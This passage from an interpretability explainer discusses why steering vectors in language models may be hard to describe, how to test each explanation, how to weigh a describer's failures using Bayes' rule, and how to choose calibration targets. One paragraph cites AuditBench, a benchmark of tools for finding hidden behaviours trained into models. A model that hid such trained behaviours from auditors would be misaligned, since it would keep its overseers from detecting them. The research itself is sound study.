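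A bad vector doesn't imply that the target is hard to describe. Braun wrote instructions for all 36 behaviours, including the ones whose vectors worked worst. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but were about equally reliable. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some of these behaviours. If the disputed vector is inconsistent, the researcher should therefore try to describe the examples instead.

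### When later layers do the work

A vector can have a clear effect without containing the information a reader is looking for. For example, a vector might make a model reply to the name of any country with its capital. The same vector produces "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't just encode one particular capital. Instead, it triggers a process in which later layers find the answer.

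Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied vectors like this for 12 tasks in six models. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf used the model's output matrix to convert the vectors into token scores. For forming plurals, forming the past tense and translating into Spanish, steering could be more than 90% accurate, but the highest-scoring tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". A researcher who saw only those tokens might think that the vector had no describable meaning, even though the task was easy to name from the steered answers.

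Nadaf also looked for the correct answers in the models' ordinary activations, by checking whether the right token was among the ten highest-scoring ones at any layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but this check failed. A small neural network trained to read the activations found the answers in five of those ten, so the first check was too weak in those cases. Scoring differences may explain some of the other five, because a steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in its first few tokens, while the check on activations looked only for the next token.

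Bazzani and Mossing found a related limit when they tested whether an NLA's descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes they made to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. A description of a steering vector has to say how the model's behaviour differs from what it would have been without the vector, so the same limit may apply.

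To test this explanation, a researcher can give one describer only the vector and another only the steered and unsteered answers. If only the second succeeds, the target can be described, but not from the vector alone. Reading activations several layers after the injection may also help. In one Mistral model, adding a vector for naming the colours of objects raised the share of correct answers found in the activations from 1% to 92%. But in the Llama and Gemma models, steering barely changed what Nadaf could read from the activations on the difficult tasks.

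*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that many vectors can have the same effect, so when a reader can't describe one vector, it is worth trying another with the same effect. If the reader can describe the second vector and the description works, the target can be put into words, even if the original vector still can't be described.

### When the model can't follow a correct description

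*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a clear case of a model that can state an instruction's meaning but not carry it out. The researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

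The model's choice evidently depended on the stated probabilities, because when Jang and colleagues swapped them, it always chose B. They tried eight prompts for making one choice at a time, including one that gave the model a sampling procedure to follow step by step, but none fixed the problem. The model did much better when they asked for a list of choices in a single answer. In all three model families where they compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, the base model was on average closer to the requested distribution, though still unreliable.

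A vector might make a model answer in verse about 30% of the time. "Answer in verse 30% of the time" would describe that effect perfectly, but a model given it as a prompt might answer in prose every time. The description's recovery share in the round-trip test would then be zero.

The researcher can test for this by rewording the description, adding a few examples, or giving it to another model. If another model produces the behaviour, the description contained the necessary information. A judge can also check whether the description predicts the steered answers, though in the verse example it would need the whole set of answers to see the 30%. Passing this check isn't enough by itself, because a vague description could also pass.

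### Tests for each explanation

The table summarises a test for each explanation and the result that would support it.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The describer is too weak | Give the same material to a better describer | The new description works |
| The scale or layer is wrong | Use settings that work on known vectors | The new readout works |
| Steering garbled the description | Have the steered model describe something easy | It fails at that too |
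| The reader has a blind spot | Use readers trained on other activations | They find the concept |
| The vector has several or inconsistent effects | Score several behaviours on each question | The scores change separately or in opposite directions |
| Later layers do the work | Describe the answers instead of the vector | Only the description of the answers works |
| The model can't follow the description | Reword it or give it to another model | The behaviour appears |
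| The target is ineffable | Run all the tests above | The vector works consistently, but every description fails |

It makes sense to check the vector's consistency first, since a better describer won't help if the vector has no stable effect. A failure may also have more than one cause. For example, a weak describer might miss one of a vector's two effects, and the model might not follow the description of the other.

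### How much a failure should count

Even after these checks, the describer might have missed a description that exists. The best way to estimate that risk is to test the describer on vectors whose targets are known to have a working description. The share on which it fails is its miss rate.

Let p be the probability, before the test, that no readable description of the target would work. Let m be the describer's miss rate, and assume that the test always fails when no such description exists. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives:

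probability that the target is ineffable = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

If 100 disputed vectors each have a 20% prior probability of having an ineffable target, then on average 20 of the targets are ineffable and 80 aren't. A describer that misses 10% of describable targets will fail on all 20 ineffable ones and on 8 of the others. Of its 28 failures, 20 are due to ineffability, so a failure raises the probability of ineffability from 20% to 71%. A describer that misses 60% of describable targets will fail on 48 of them, for a total of 68 failures, so a failure raises the probability only to 29%.

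The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who starts at 5% should end up at 34% after a failure by the better describer and 8% after a failure by the worse one. A report of a failure should therefore give the miss rate, so that readers can update from their own priors.

A small calibration set leaves a describer's miss rate very uncertain. If it fails on 2 of 20 known targets, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With a 20% prior probability of ineffability, the probability after a failure could be anywhere from about 44% to 95%.

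Adding a second describer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two describers each miss 60% of describable targets. If their misses are independent, they will both fail on 36% of those targets, and a double failure raises the probability that a target can't be described from 20% to 41%. If they always miss the same targets, that probability stays at 29%, where it was after the first failure. Two copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the second case.

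### Choosing fair calibration targets

The calibration targets have to be about as complex as the disputed one. The MATS researchers' oracle detected a pirate vector so weak that a language model reading the steered text noticed no change, yet it barely beat guessing at recognising sycophancy. Suppose a describer misses 5% of targets like pirates and 60% of subtle writing styles. If it fails to describe a writing style, the probability that the style is ineffable is 29%, but using the 5% miss rate would put it at 83%.

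How well a tool finds a behaviour can depend as much on how researchers produced the behaviour as on the behaviour itself. *AuditBench* (2026) tests tools for finding hidden behaviours in models trained in several ways. On models trained in two of those ways, some tools lowered an investigating agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with its default tools. A describer calibrated on vectors from written instructions might likewise do worse on vectors from one person's emails.

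A fair calibration set for a writing-style vector could start with paragraph-long instructions that each combine several subtle habits, such as understating bad news, avoiding direct praise and ending on a practical detail. The researcher would check that each instruction produces those habits when used as a prompt, then use it to generate examples and build a vector from them. The describer would get the vector or the steered answers, but not the instruction. The calibration vectors should also match the disputed vector in layer, strength, consistency and number of effects.

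These targets might still be easier to describe than the disputed one, because each started as something a person could write down. For a harder test, critics could describe the styles of several human authors, and the researcher could keep the authors for whom a critic's description works as a prompt. Those styles are describable, even though nobody wrote the original texts by following the description.

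### What would support each sense of "ineffable"

The evidence needed depends on which of the four claims someone is making.

The claim that a target has no short name is the easiest to support. A researcher could put each of 50,000 dictionary words into "Give me a ___ answer" and compare the effect with the vector's. If no word comes close but a paragraph works well, the target probably has no one-word name. Short phrases are harder to rule out, since 50,000 words make 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

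A list of failed attempts is enough to support the claim that no describer has yet found a description. The list should include each describer and the material it had. A better model or a more perceptive reader could later make the claim false by finding a description.

Failure to describe a vector supports the claim that no readable description works only if the vector has a consistent effect and the describers are varied and rarely miss comparable targets. The evidence is stronger if another kind of text, such as ten sample answers in the prompt or an unreadable string found by a search, reproduces the behaviour when every description fails. The model can then produce the behaviour from text, so the problem is more likely to be in describing it. This still wouldn't prove the claim, because nobody can test every possible paragraph.

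However, a failed search can never prove that no prompt of any kind works. A researcher could test every one-token prompt, but that would rule out only those prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Mishra and colleagues call an exhaustive search intractable because the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. Their proof avoids the search, but it covers exact activations and not behaviour.

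Practical searches can miss prompts that work because they try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, as happened with Akar's conversion of soft prompts into real tokens. A researcher could make a failed search more informative by building vectors from the effects of known prompts and counting how often the search finds text that reproduces them. If it misses only 1% of these vectors, a failure on the disputed vector would raise the probability that no prompt works from, say, 20% to about 96%. But that figure assumes that any prompt for the disputed vector would be as easy to find as the known ones, and prompts that work for it could be much rarer.
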